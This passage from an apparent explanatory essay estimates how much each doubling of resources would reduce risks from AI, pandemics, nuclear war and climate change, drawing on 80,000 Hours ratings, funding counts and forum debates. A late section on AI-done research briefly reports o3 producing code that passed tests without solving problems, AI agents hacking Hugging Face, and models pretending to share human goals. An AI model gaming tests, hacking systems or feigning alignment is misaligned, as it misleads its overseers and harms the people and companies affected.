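Critics of the rule in the discussion worried most about very neglected fields. A brilliant plan to cut air pollution in China could fail because regulations on foreign funding prevent anyone from paying for it. One commenter had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and found no organisations working on it, so donors had nothing to fund. A patient donor could pay people to start some, but the commenter doubted that the returns would be logarithmic.

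80,000 Hours accepts part of this point. It counts neglect in a problem's favour only if others ignore the problem for bad reasons, and it gives ageing as a doubtful case, since many scientists neglect it because they think it is very hard to solve. It defends neglectedness on the grounds that society is far from efficient at doing good. Some people also don't value what is at stake. For example, the interests of future generations may get little money simply because few people today care about them, in which case the lack of money is not evidence that the problem is hard. A field that nobody has tried may also be easier than people think.

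This seems right, but we have to ask why a field is small before we assign it an ordinary f. An ordinary f is reasonable if the budget is low because people are indifferent to the problem, but f should be lower if capable people looked at the problem and left.

### Does long failure make a problem less tractable?

A defender of the rule in the same discussion imagined a high school student who has spent 100 hours failing to solve a maths problem. The chance of solving it in the next 100 hours is obviously below 100% and probably above 1%, because the student might find a trick. An estimate below 3% would need strong evidence that the problem is hard, such as concepts the student has tried and failed to understand. A critic replied that the chance might well be below 1% for a student who had run out of tools and couldn't learn new material. They never settled whether real researchers are more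 like that student or more like one with a library to consult.

Failure to solve a problem lowers our estimate of f, but slowly. Suppose a field's f, as a share of the remaining problem, is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, for an average of about 5%. After ten doublings of total effort without a solution, the lower value has become more likely and the average falls to 2.7%. After twenty, it falls to 1.2%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of doublings rather than years, so if three people have worked on a problem for fifty years without solving it, their failure is only weak evidence that f is low.

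Tractability can also be low when success might be close to certain or close to impossible and we don't know which. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a city council vote with even odds. Lobbying the councillors might change the result if they are undecided, but it probably won't if they will all follow a mayor who has already decided. An outsider who doesn't know the mayor's position would still give even odds in the second case.

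In Forethought's model, a unit of effort always shifts the log-odds of success (the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is now the chance of success) by the same amount, α. The gain in probability is then about α × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the expected gain is about 1/25 of what it would be if p were known to be 50%. In Forethought's own, much less extreme case, p is the chance that humanity, if it survives, achieves a future nearly as good as possible. Forethought finds that uncertainty about p cuts the expected effect of work by about 60%, a factor of 2.5, which is well below a factor of 100. But Forethought also thinks α varies enormously between problems, and the model sets no limit on that variation.

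### Hard ceilings and redrawn boundaries

In August 2025 the researcher Lizka Vaintrob, who accepts Kwa's basic argument, criticised how people use it. One of her worries is that people often apply the framework to approaches, such as vaccines or AI alignment research, that could solve only part of the underlying problem even with unlimited money. She doubts, for example, that any amount of technical alignment research could nearly eliminate the risk of rogue AI systems making the Earth uninhabitable.

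Suppose an approach could remove at most 5% of a risk, and doing so would take twenty doublings of resources. Then f is 0.25%, which is below Kwa's floor even though the approach works and there is a clear plan for using it. Kwa's argument fails here because even 1,000 times the resources can't solve 10% of the problem. Vaintrob's solution is to count only the part of the problem that the approach can solve. Importance is then 5% of its former value and f is 5%, which gives the same answer as before but makes the 5% limit explicit.

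She also describes a "cause-stuffing pump", a way to make almost any cause look better. Suppose a project aims to vaccinate 100 people, has a budget of $10,000, and would reach ten more of them if the budget doubled. Now suppose we redefine the problem to include 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Importance rises about 1,000-fold and the budget stays the same. The true f also falls 1,000-fold, but someone who relies on the rule of thumb will lower their estimate of it by a factor of at most 100.

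| How the problem is defined | People | f | Expected vaccinations from another $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 people | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| War zone included, true f | 100,100 | 0.01% | 10 |
| War zone included, f cut only 100-fold | 100,100 | 0.1% | 100 |

The project now looks ten times better, though the extra money would still vaccinate the same ten people. With Kwa's floor of 1% instead of 0.1%, it would look 100 times better.

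Kwa could reply that the rule never applied to the people in the war zone, because there is no plan of attack for them. That is a fair defence, but the mistake is easy to miss when a problem has both reachable and unreachable parts. Vaintrob admits she made it herself in documents about preparing for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. It is natural to include an ideal allocation of resources beyond Earth in the picture of success, but this adds enormous importance that present-day work may be unable to affect.

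This is consistent with 80,000 Hours' warning that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Choosing the best part of a problem raises the actual return per dollar, while adding hopeless parts raises only our estimate of that return, and only if we don't lower f enough.

Vaintrob also warns against defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance but narrowly when estimating its neglectedness. Her example is improving institutional decision-making. Saner governments and companies would bring huge benefits, and few people work on this under that name, but much other work also makes institutions saner. Anyone who counts only the labelled work will overstate the return, unless they lower f to allow for this indirect effort.

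Comparisons based on a sample of spending can go wrong in the same way. American spending in one year may be most of the total spent on one problem but a small part of the total spent on another, so the ratio between the two samples can differ greatly from the ratio between the totals.

Vaintrob's remedy is to start from the work a donor would fund and define the problem to match. For the intelligence explosion, the problem might become "advance research on the issues it would raise" rather than "prepare for it", and its importance would be lower. One could instead keep the broad mission and count everything that contributes to it, or keep the narrow budget and cut f heavily. All three factors need to describe the same thing. A broad definition is still useful when some projects help with many parts of a problem at once, though she would prefer to assess those projects separately.

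### When to use the rule

The rule is safest for narrow, similar problems that we can picture solving, such as malaria and diabetes, when we don't know what a solution would cost. In those cases a claim like Bernard's needs a specific reason, such as a missing plan, a low ceiling or a known cost. We can't use the rule to estimate f for a broad or speculative problem that nobody has examined, because the rule's lower limit assumes that a large enough budget would solve much of the problem.

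Even where the rule applies, it allows tractability to differ by a factor of 100 between problems. That is as large as the gap in total scores that 80,000 Hours wants before it has reasonable confidence in a ranking.

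## How did 80,000 Hours rate AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change?

Tractability can differ so much between problems that comparing AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change requires a separate value of f for each. The best-known ratings come from 80,000 Hours. Starting in 2016, it scored a list of global problems on scale, neglectedness and solvability, and published a longer article on each, called a problem profile. It later dropped the scores and described tractability in words.

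The percentages in this table come from the 2017 rubric, in which a score of 4 out of 8 means that doubling the effort solves 1% of the problem.

| Risk | Solvability score | Share removed by a doubling | Verbal rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 out of 8 (2017, 2018) | about 1% | "moderately tractable" (undated) |
| Pandemics | untraced | unknown | "moderately tractable" (2020); "promising approaches" (current profile) |
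| Nuclear war | untraced | unknown | "somewhat-to-moderately tractable" (undated); "somewhat tractable" (current profile) |
| Climate change | 4 out of 8 (2016 profile, quoted in 2019) | 1%, if the rubric applies | "more tractable than many other global catastrophic risks" (2022) |

80,000 Hours probably scored the solvability of pandemics and nuclear war too. *Best problems to work on?*, a blog post, plotted 80,000 Hours' table of problems as a three-dimensional chart, with colour showing each problem's total score. But exact values can't be read off the chart, and no quoted copy of either solvability score has turned up. Any percentage per doubling attributed to 80,000 Hours for either risk would need an archived page to support it.

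The AI figure comes from Wiblin's 2017 profile. He put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence in the next 100 years at 1% to 10%, and annual funding at $10 million. He thought doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1%.

Rachel Sadoff, then a student at Harvard, quoted the same solvability score from 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*. Sadoff called 1% negligible and AI risk "utterly unsolvable". This considers only f and ignores p and R. If p is between 1% and 10% and R is $10 million, removing 1% of the risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points for another $10 million a year, which would be very cheap. Sadoff's stronger objection is that 80,000 Hours never explained where its 10% came from.

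We know that climate change scored 4 for solvability because Hare Robertson (2019) quoted the score in *Updated Climate Change problem profile* while arguing for a higher one. The 4 may never have meant 1%, since 80,000 Hours published the profile in spring 2016 and didn't define solvability as a share per doubling until February 2017. Unless someone rescored the problem afterwards, the 4 began as a qualitative judgement and was matched to a percentage later. It also covered only part of the subject, because 80,000 Hours' *New report* (2016) introduced the profile as one on extreme climate change, meaning the small chance of very large temperature increases.

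AI and climate change both scored 4 for solvability in those years, so that factor did not separate them. The large gaps between areas came from the other factors. Effective Altruism Concepts reports that the 2016 list rated AI risk over 1,000 times more promising than health in the developing world, the lowest-rated of its ten areas.

A reader called OmariZi later asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why 80,000 Hours ranked problems so differently when it gave them such similar tractability labels. AI and factory farming were both "moderately tractable" and nuclear security was "somewhat-to-moderately tractable", yet AI was a top priority and factory farming was well below it. Ben, who replied for 80,000 Hours, pointed to the numerical scores behind the labels. AI and factory farming had similar scores for neglectedness and solvability, but the organisation thought the AI problem was 100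 to 1,000 times larger in scale.

If the AI profile still scored tractability at 4 out of 8 at that point, "moderately tractable" meant roughly a 1% reduction in risk per doubling of resources. I wouldn't apply that figure to pandemics, where a different author used the same words without a score.

### What evidence was there for the scores?

80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting the future, while scale and neglectedness are mostly about things that already exist. For some problems, past results can guide the score, as in global health, where decades of spending on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis give a fair idea of what more money would achieve. Where progress needs new techniques, the scores usually come from judgement calls, "ideally based on a survey of expert opinion".

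The organisation also lists some rules of thumb. It asks whether rigorous evidence supports any of the available interventions, whether anyone could test promising ideas cheaply, and whether there are theoretical reasons to expect progress. It also looks for long shots that would solve much of the problem if they worked. These are sensible questions, but it isn't obvious how to get from the answers to an estimate of 1% rather than 0.1% or 10%.

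For the AI profile, 80,000 Hours consulted many experts, including Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*; Jan Leike, then a machine learning researcher at DeepMind; Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's largest donors. Wiblin doesn't attribute the 1% to any of them or report what each thought a doubling would do. Most of those he names worked in the field or funded it, so they presumably already believed progress was possible.

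He expected "quite rapid progress early on" because so few people had worked on the problem, and he thought humanity could probably overcome the technical challenge if it made the effort. But he also wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow.

The optimistic parts are hard to reconcile with the score. Doubling $10 million a year twenty times gives about $10 trillion a year, which at 1% per doubling would remove only a fifth of the risk. Perhaps Wiblin expected much of the danger to remain after researchers had solved the technical problem, or perhaps 1% was just a cautious round number. He doesn't show how he derived the figure, so the reason is unclear.

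The climate profile's one-line reason for its score, which Hare Robertson quotes, was that coordination is difficult because of free riders (countries that leave others to pay for cutting emissions), although "some options such as efficiency are straightforward". Elsewhere the profile mentioned that many countries had missed their own targets. Both points are relevant to tractability, but neither quantifies f.

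Hare Robertson tried to calculate how much of the climate problem a doubling of investment would solve. Project Drawdown, a research group, had costed 80 climate solutions at $29.6 trillion for 2020 to 2050 and estimated that together they would avoid 1,034 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions at the 2018 rate would total about 1,110 billion tonnes over the same period. Climate investment was running at $463 billion a year, or $13.9 trillion over thirty years, so doubling it would pay for a little under half of the programme. He concluded that a doubling would solve 10% to 100% of the problem, and proposed raising the score from 4 to 6, which corresponds to solving 10%.

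He admits the calculation has many flaws. One is that a tonne of carbon dioxide isn't a unit of catastrophic risk. A worse one is that he paired the new solvability score with a neglectedness score of 4, which stands for $1 billion a year on the rubric, although he had costed a doubling of $463 billion. Together, the two scores imply that an extra $1 billion a year would solve 10% of climate change, which by his own figures overstates the return more than 400-fold. Still, he was right that the existing score had almost no argument behind it.

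80,000 Hours' *Why and how to work on nuclear security* (2016), which launched the nuclear profile, warned that existing government interest made it harder for one more person to influence the outcome. This is an argument about neglectedness, so if government interest had also lowered the solvability score, the framework would have counted it twice.

80,000 Hours' current profile, *Nuclear weapons*, rates progress as "somewhat tractable" because there are several intermediate goals to aim for, but it adds that there is a real risk of causing harm. Because f is an expected value, projects that make war more likely offset those that make it less likely, and a field with many of both could have an f close to zero. We can't tell from "somewhat tractable" how much the risk of harm lowered the rating.

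The most careful reasoning about pandemics is in Lewis's *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2020). He saw several ways to reduce the risk incrementally, but expected no "silver bullets" because the danger has many causes. On that basis, 80,000 Hours rated the problem "moderately tractable". It estimated current spending, adjusted for quality, at about $1 billion a year. Its newer profile, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, mentions promising approaches in research, policy and defensive technology, but again doesn't quantify tractability.

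### Why did the numbers disappear?

Arden Koehler, the website director at 80,000 Hours, explained the change in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wrote that earlier versions of the site had numerical weightings, but the organisation moved away from them because it didn't think the rough calculations behind the numbers "were actually driving our views", and because the results seemed more precise than they were.

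In their place, Koehler said, she surveys staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, and the team discusses the list internally. One "point person" then decides, without a vote or a formula for combining the answers. Koehler was the point person for this list, so she expected her own views to have an outsized influence. She treats the previous list as a prior and adjusts it. The ranking often changes because advisers have changed their minds or something has happened in the world, without anyone redoing the research on a problem. The team had only two research staff at the time.

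80,000 Hours doesn't publish the surveys. Readers in the same discussion pointed out that the six advisers listed on its website all had close ties to effective altruism. Koehler replied that many more advisers weren't listed, and that the bottleneck was finding credible domain experts willing to give their time. She added that people who share the organisation's values tend to be keener to work with it. If most of the people surveyed have chosen to work on AI safety or biosecurity, their answers could easily overstate how tractable those problems are, though they could also understate it because these people know the obstacles best.

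One commenter suggested that 80,000 Hours build a new scoring model from the factors that actually drove its views. Koehler wasn't sure this was worth the time and thought the new model would probably have the same false precision. She said importance, tractability and neglectedness still substantially shape the ranking.

I think dropping the scores was honest, because a published number that doesn't affect the decision misleads people about how the decision was made. But it also made the ratings harder to check. Hare Robertson could argue that 1% should be 10%, and anyone could check his arithmetic, which isn't possible with a label like "somewhat tractable". And because each new list starts from the last one, the judgements behind the 2016 scores may still affect the ranking, although readers can no longer see them.

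### Has tractability moved any of the four risks?

Under the verbal system, AI was in the top group. Nuclear security was a "second-highest priority" area, according to OmariZi, and so was extreme climate change, according to the forum's encyclopedia entry *Climate change*. In October 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* moved climate change down to "other pressing problems", alongside global health, and moved factory farming up to the top problems.

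Climate change fell even though 80,000 Hours thought it "plausibly more tractable" than at least some of the problems above it. It argued that carbon emissions provide a clear measure of success, which makes it easier to find out what works. Its examples included Germany's solar subsidies, which helped cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020, and the one-third fall in British emissions per person since 2007. 80,000 Hours' current profile, *Climate change*, also relies on measurability.

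This idea of tractability is closer to the organisation's 2013 test of evidence strength than to f. A field can have excellent evidence but a modest f, especially if its best-tested projects already have funding.

80,000 Hours decided that climate change's advantage in tractability didn't outweigh the differences in scale and neglectedness. It put the direct risk of extinction from climate change below one in a million. Annual climate finance had nearly doubled, from about $640 billion in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion in the latest estimate. Since solvability is defined by how much of a problem would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it, 80,000 Hours could have asked how much of the problem this increase had solved. It used the increase only as evidence that climate change had become less neglected.

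In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict, because nuclear risks are a major part of the worst scenarios for great power war. It also added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list and removed "meta" problems, such as improving institutional decision-making, mainly for simplicity. It did not attribute any of these changes to a problem turning out to be easier or harder than expected.

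The merger makes it harder to work out a separate f for nuclear war from the list. Reducing the chance of a war between the US and China is different work from preventing a false alarm from starting a nuclear exchange, and doubling the effort could achieve much more in one than in the other. 80,000 Hours still has its nuclear profile online and lists nuclear weapons safety and security as a career path.

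Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the resulting list in January. Power-seeking AI systems came first, extreme concentration of power second, engineered pandemics third and a group of emerging challenges fourth. Great power conflict, which now covered nuclear weapons, was fifth. Climate change was ninth and last, behind factory farming, wild animal suffering and global health.

80,000 Hours kept this order in its own later version of the page. It names four main influences on the ranking: its view that transformative AI could arrive soon, its focus on catastrophic and existential risks, its concern for future generations, and its openness to problems where nobody is sure what to do or whether work has much effect. This openness bears on tractability because it makes the organisation willing to back a problem whose f may be close to zero, but it doesn't provide an estimate of f.

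The organisation's 2026 career guide explains the search for top problems in a similar way. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours says it wanted to know which existential risks were "the biggest and most neglected".

The organisation's funding figures have also changed a great deal. In 2024 it wrote that climate change received about ten times as much money as biosecurity. On its 2026 page, it put funding for work on engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year, or 1/500th of climate funding. The two comparisons may cover different work, since the first was about biosecurity in general. But anyone combining a value of f with one of these budgets has to choose between amounts that differ by a factor of around 50.

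The ratings for nuclear war and climate change are also likely to go out of date. Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused on the transition to artificial general intelligence. It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI, and warns that its views on them will rest mainly on past research.

### How do other funders rate tractability?

Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, has taken a different approach to the same difficulty. In *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities*, its researchers write that quantifying impact without good data or feedback can feel like "pulling numbers out of thin air". They include climate change and global catastrophic risks among the areas where this is a problem.

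Elo ratings come from chess, where they estimate players' strength from the results of their games against each other. Grant evaluators can use the same method to turn many choices between pairs of grants into a ranking. The ratings don't give the percentage of risk reduced per doubling of resources, and they apply to funding opportunities rather than whole problems. Evaluators therefore don't have to decide what counts as "the problem", but each comparison still depends on their sense of what is tractable.

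Coefficient Giving uses tractability as one of its criteria for choosing causes. Its *Strategic cause selection* discusses tractability in words and gives no percentage per doubling of resources for any of the four risks. Agreement between Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours wouldn't be independent confirmation, because 80,000 Hours' 2016 climate profile relied mainly on reports that Coefficient Giving had published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, and 80,000 Hours still names the funder as one of its main sources of research and advice.

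## How much AI risk would a doubling of safety work remove?

Wiblin's estimate of 1% per doubling dates from 2017, when he put the field's funding at $10 million a year. Other estimates, converted to the same form, range from about 0.2% to 10%. They are based on judgement, or on models whose most important input is a guess. Surveys of experts have covered p, the size of the risk, but not how far more work would reduce it.

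### A billion dollars for 1% of catastrophes

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe. They put that risk at 0.1% or more over the coming century, so the spending would lower it by at least 0.001 percentage points.

Two surveys give some support for the value of p. The median was 5% both among 352 AI researchers and among people at a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% to be very conservative. The 1% is only their own estimate, and they write that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

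Converting the 1% to f requires a budget and a timetable. They give no timetable, and their closest figure for a budget is the under $30 million a year spent by the only major foundation focused on the problem. If R is $30 million, spending the whole billion in one year multiplies the budget by 34, which is 5.1 doublings, so f is 0.2%. Spreading the billion over ten years makes f about 0.5%. Spreading it over 33 years doubles the budget each year relative to R, so f is 1%. These values of f are all minimums because the original 1% was a minimum.

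The cost depends more on p than on any of this. Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points costs $10 billion if p is 0.1%, but $200 million if p is 5%, as in the surveys.

### What is one basis point worth?

Many of the prices quoted per basis point go back to *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01…* (2021), a question that Linchuan Zhang posted on the EA Forum. He answered that donors should fund work that reliably removes a basis point of existential risk for about $100 million. He would go up to $300 million for urgent grants and leaned weakly against paying $1 billion. These figures are the most he thought a donor should pay to reduce any existential risk, not estimates of what AI safety work achieves.

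They do imply a minimum f. If p is 10% and R is $100 million, a doubling costs $100 million and has to remove 0.01 percentage points of risk, so f must be at least 0.1%. If R is $1.85 billion, roughly what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, the minimum f rises to 1.9% at the same cost per percentage point.

Zhang reached the $100 million by extrapolating from a single unnamed project that people had recently become willing to fund. A friend of his divided the money available by the risk remaining and then applied a discount. Another commenter calculated a price of $34 million to $340 million from someone else's belief that small grants for reducing existential risk were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants, but warned that this was "not the right way" to do it. The three answers are close, but all are based on how much money donors had or how good they already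 believed the work to be.

In September 2022 Zhang added a note calling his figures off-the-cuff and "very not robust". He worried that other people would rely too heavily on them, and thought there were more reasons to raise the price than to lower it. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* draws partly on Zhang's discussion for its table of benchmarks, and notes that it is unclear whether most commenters meant the risk over a century. At least one meant the risk per year.

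### Where 5–10% per doubling comes from

Some models start from a field of ideal size and work backwards. If 100,000 people would cut existential risk from AI by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns from the first person onwards, each of the 16.6 doublings from one person to 100,000 removes 1.2 points. If the risk is now 30%, f, the share of the risk that a doubling removes, is 4%. If instead growing from 350 people to 10,000 would remove ten points, with linear returns, doubling the 350 removes 0.36 points and f is 1.2%. The answer depends on the size of the ideal field and the risk it would remove, which are both guesses.

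The highest figure is a 5–10% relative reduction in risk per doubling of all the research done so far. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* uses it in a calculator for students choosing a career. The calculator's creator calls the effect of safety research the parameter "I'm least confident about" and says nobody has measured it. For lack of a better estimate, the creator took the figure from a comment on the EA Forum.

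A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* proposed the same framework, "an x% reduction of risk per doubling", to correct a common mistake. The original calculation assumed the research community had a 10% chance of averting disaster and divided that by the number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, the average contribution is 0.01 percentage points. But if returns have been logarithmic since the first researcher, the thousandth adds only 0.0014 points, about a seventh of the average. Growing from one researcher to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, so the 10% corresponds to an f of 1%.

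The 5–10% refers to a doubling of all research so far, so a funder can't apply it directly to an annual budget. The number of technical AI safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year, so all past work adds up to roughly five years at the current rate. Doubling the workforce for one year increases that total by about 21%, or 0.28 of a doubling, which would remove 1.4% to 2.8% of the risk.

The figure also has to account for safety work that backfires, perhaps by making dangerous systems easier to sell. If a doubling has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%, the expected reduction, f, is 8%. If those chances are 60% and 40%, f is 2%.

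| Estimate | Base | Origin of the number | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, 2017 | $10 million a year | judgement | 1% |
| Greaves and MacAskill, 2021 | $30 million a year | judgement, meant as a minimum | 0.2% to 1% |
| Zhang's $100 million price, 2021 | $100 million a year, p = 10% | willingness to pay | at least 0.1% needed |
| Ideal field of 10,000 | 350 people, p = 30% | model with guessed endpoints | 1.2% |
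| Ideal field of 100,000 | 350 people, p = 30% | model with guessed endpoints | 4% |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* | all research so far | forum comment | 5–10% |

The estimates at the top and bottom of this table differ partly because they use different bases. Converted to a one-year doubling, the calculator's figure is within a factor of three of Wiblin's. This agreement is not very reassuring, because none of the estimates is based on data.

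More elaborate models have the same problem. An early grant proposal from the Global Priorities Project planned to model the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work with diminishing returns, and described estimating the parameters as a major part of the job. Charles Jones's *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, an economic model of how much society should spend, yields large sums mainly because standard estimates of the value of a life are high (US government agencies use around $10 million). When lives are valued this highly, heavy spending can be worthwhile even at a low f, so an argument for a large budget isn't evidence that f is high.

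### How many people work on AI safety, and with how much money?

The common claim that fewer than 10,000 people work on the risks from AI probably comes from Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours. His article *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* says that someone who switched career now could "likely be among the first 10,000 people" helping with the transition to advanced AI. This is encouragement to join early, so it is a poor basis for estimating R. The same article says there are probably under 10,000 researchers working on frontier AI, but those are the people building the systems.

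Todd and 80,000 Hours both estimate that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control research. These are a single estimate, because both texts are versions of the same chapter. Todd puts the number of people working directly on AI-enabled concentration of power in the tens.

A 2025 count by organisation came close to this, with about 600 full-time technical staff and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The equivalent total for 2022 was 400, but the newer count included people the older one had missed, so the field grew by less than the totals suggest. The newer count still leaves out many academics and Chinese institutes. It listed ten technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a member estimated 18. But it also included 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a researcher thought perhaps a quarter of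 their work was relevant.

Funding has grown much faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a grantmaking platform, lists the main funders, whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The 2026 total is partly a forecast and includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

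More than half of the total comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation, Resolution, is 16 times what Wiblin counted for the whole field in 2017.

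On these figures, funding will have doubled 1.7 times in a single year, but the amount of work can hardly have kept pace. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its expansion, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries, which can attract better people but means paying more for the same work. Fellowships should produce another 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than the entire 2025 count, but few of them will be as productive in their first year as an experienced researcher. An f estimated for a doubling of effort is therefore too high for a sudden doubling of money.

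### What happens when the companies count too?

Manifund's bulletin covers grants, so it omits what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The 2025 staff count listed 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta, plus a few governance staff, counted separately. Headcounts understate the companies' share of safety resources if their researchers use far more computing power than outsiders can afford.

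Suppose that doubling all safety work, inside and outside the companies, would remove 5% of the risk. If company spending is as useful per dollar as grants, the effect of doubling the grants alone depends on how much the companies already spend:

| Company safety spending | All safety spending | Risk removed by doubling $1.85 billion of grants |
|---|---|---|
| none | $1.85 billion | 5% |
| $1.85 billion | $3.7 billion | 2.9% |
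| $5.55 billion | $7.4 billion | 1.6% |

A donor who applies the 5% figure for the whole field to grants alone would overstate the return by a factor of 1.7 in the second row and 3.1 in the third. If some company work is less useful than a grant, for instance because it mainly prevents embarrassing answers from a chatbot, counting it in full makes the field look better funded than it is.

### What do past doublings show?

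An increase from Wiblin's $10 million to $1.85 billion is about 7.5 doublings. If each doubling had removed 10% of the original risk, three quarters of it would be gone, compared with 7.5% if each had removed 1%. By this reasoning, it should be easy to tell a high f from a low one.

But expert estimates of AI risk have barely moved. The survey of AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill used came out in 2018 and had a median of 5%. Todd cites a 2023 survey in which the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was over 5%. At 21% growth a year, the technical workforce doubled about 1.4 times in those five years. If nothing else had changed and each doubling removed 10% of the risk (an f of 10%), a 5% risk would have fallen to 4.3%. With an f of 1%, it would have fallen to 4.9%. A survey median is too imprecise to detect the drop to 4.9%, and respondents' rounding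 could hide the drop to 4.3%.

AI systems also became much more capable. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the previous year's. Risk estimates might therefore have risen without the extra safety work. If they would have risen from 5% to 6%, safety work reduced them by a sixth, and f was about 12%. If they would have risen only to 5.1%, f was about 1.4%. The flat median is consistent with both values of f, because nobody observed what would have happened without the extra work.

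A subtler problem with surveys like this is that someone who gave a 5% risk in 2018 was already taking into account the safety research they expected other people to do. If the field then grew as they had expected, they had no reason to lower their estimate, however effective the research was. Only unexpected growth would affect the estimate. Growth is also partly a response to danger. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster because transformative AI may arrive soon. Funding and estimated risk could therefore easily rise together, even if every grant reduced the risk.

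Comparing today's risk with what it would be today without the field would isolate f. One participant in Zhang's discussion imagined that the roughly 100 people then researching existential risks had vanished, along with everything they had produced, and would have been at least twice as worried about AI. Growing from one person to 100 takes 6.6 doublings, so if that growth halved the risk, each doubling removed about 10% of what remained. If the count starts at ten people, each removed about 19%. This is one person's impression, and the early work of founding the field may have been worth more than any later doubling. But the comparison is the relevant one, and researchers could survey a wider range of experts about it.

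### What is a doubling when AI systems do the research?

People and money were reasonable measures of R when humans did nearly all safety research. Now computing power and the AI systems that run on it are also important resources. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power, and according to Manifund, Nvidia committed $250 million worth of computing power in October 2026 to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

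Suppose AI assistants make every safety researcher twice as productive and add 10% to the budget. This doubles labour but raises spending by only 0.14 of a doubling. The same research would therefore give an f about seven times higher when measured against spending than when measured against labour.

The effect could become much larger if AI systems do safety research. Todd writes that once they can do the work of mid-level engineers, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of such engineers, which would multiply the frontier research workforce more than a hundredfold. If safety research also grew a hundredfold, that would be 6.6 doublings, which would remove 6.6% of the risk if f is 1% and about a third if f is 5%.

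There are good reasons to expect more than this. AI labour can be copied and doesn't need years of training, which would ease the shortage of people that now limits funders. Todd describes the hope that researchers can align today's relatively weak systems and then use them to design and monitor the next generation, repeating the process with each generation. If that works, early success would make later work more productive, and each doubling could achieve more than the last.

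One argument for lower returns is that the same AI labour also speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Todd cites an estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought that a hundredfold increase in the AI research workforce would most likely produce three years of progress in one, and possibly ten. If safety research speeds up by the same amount, it gets through three years of work while the systems it has to make safe also advance by three years. Safety research may speed up less than that, because it competes with capabilities research for chips and the leading companies are in a race. Those companies also have to adopt its findings, and without legislation much of that is voluntary.

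Research done by AI can also be unreliable in ways that are hard to spot. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model often produced code that passed its tests without solving the problem. More recently, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers who rely on systems like these have to use part of the extra labour to check the work. Checking is fairly easy when the task is to speed up a program or reproduce a known flaw. It is much harder when the task is to judge whether a more capable system is only pretending to share our goals, where a mistake would do the most damage. Cheap AI labour should therefore raise f most for work that people can easily verify, and a hundredfold increase in output could be worth far fewer than 6.6 doublings of trustworthy research.

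## How much pandemic risk would a doubling of biosecurity work remove?

Biosecurity means preventing and containing disease outbreaks, whether they start naturally, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. The best-known estimate of how much it could reduce extinction risk comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They assumed that spending $250 billion over a century would remove 1% of the risk that biological weapons wipe out humanity. This figure can be traced to its origin, unlike Wiblin's 1% for AI, but the last step in deriving it is still a guess.

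### Where the 1% comes from

The World Bank estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the same 20% to deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare. For human extinction they cut the figure to 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to get past vaccines and drugs. They called this conservative, and it may be, but they had no data to test it. They also knew of no study measuring how much risk existing health security programmes had removed, even though the US government was spending almost $13 billion a year on them.

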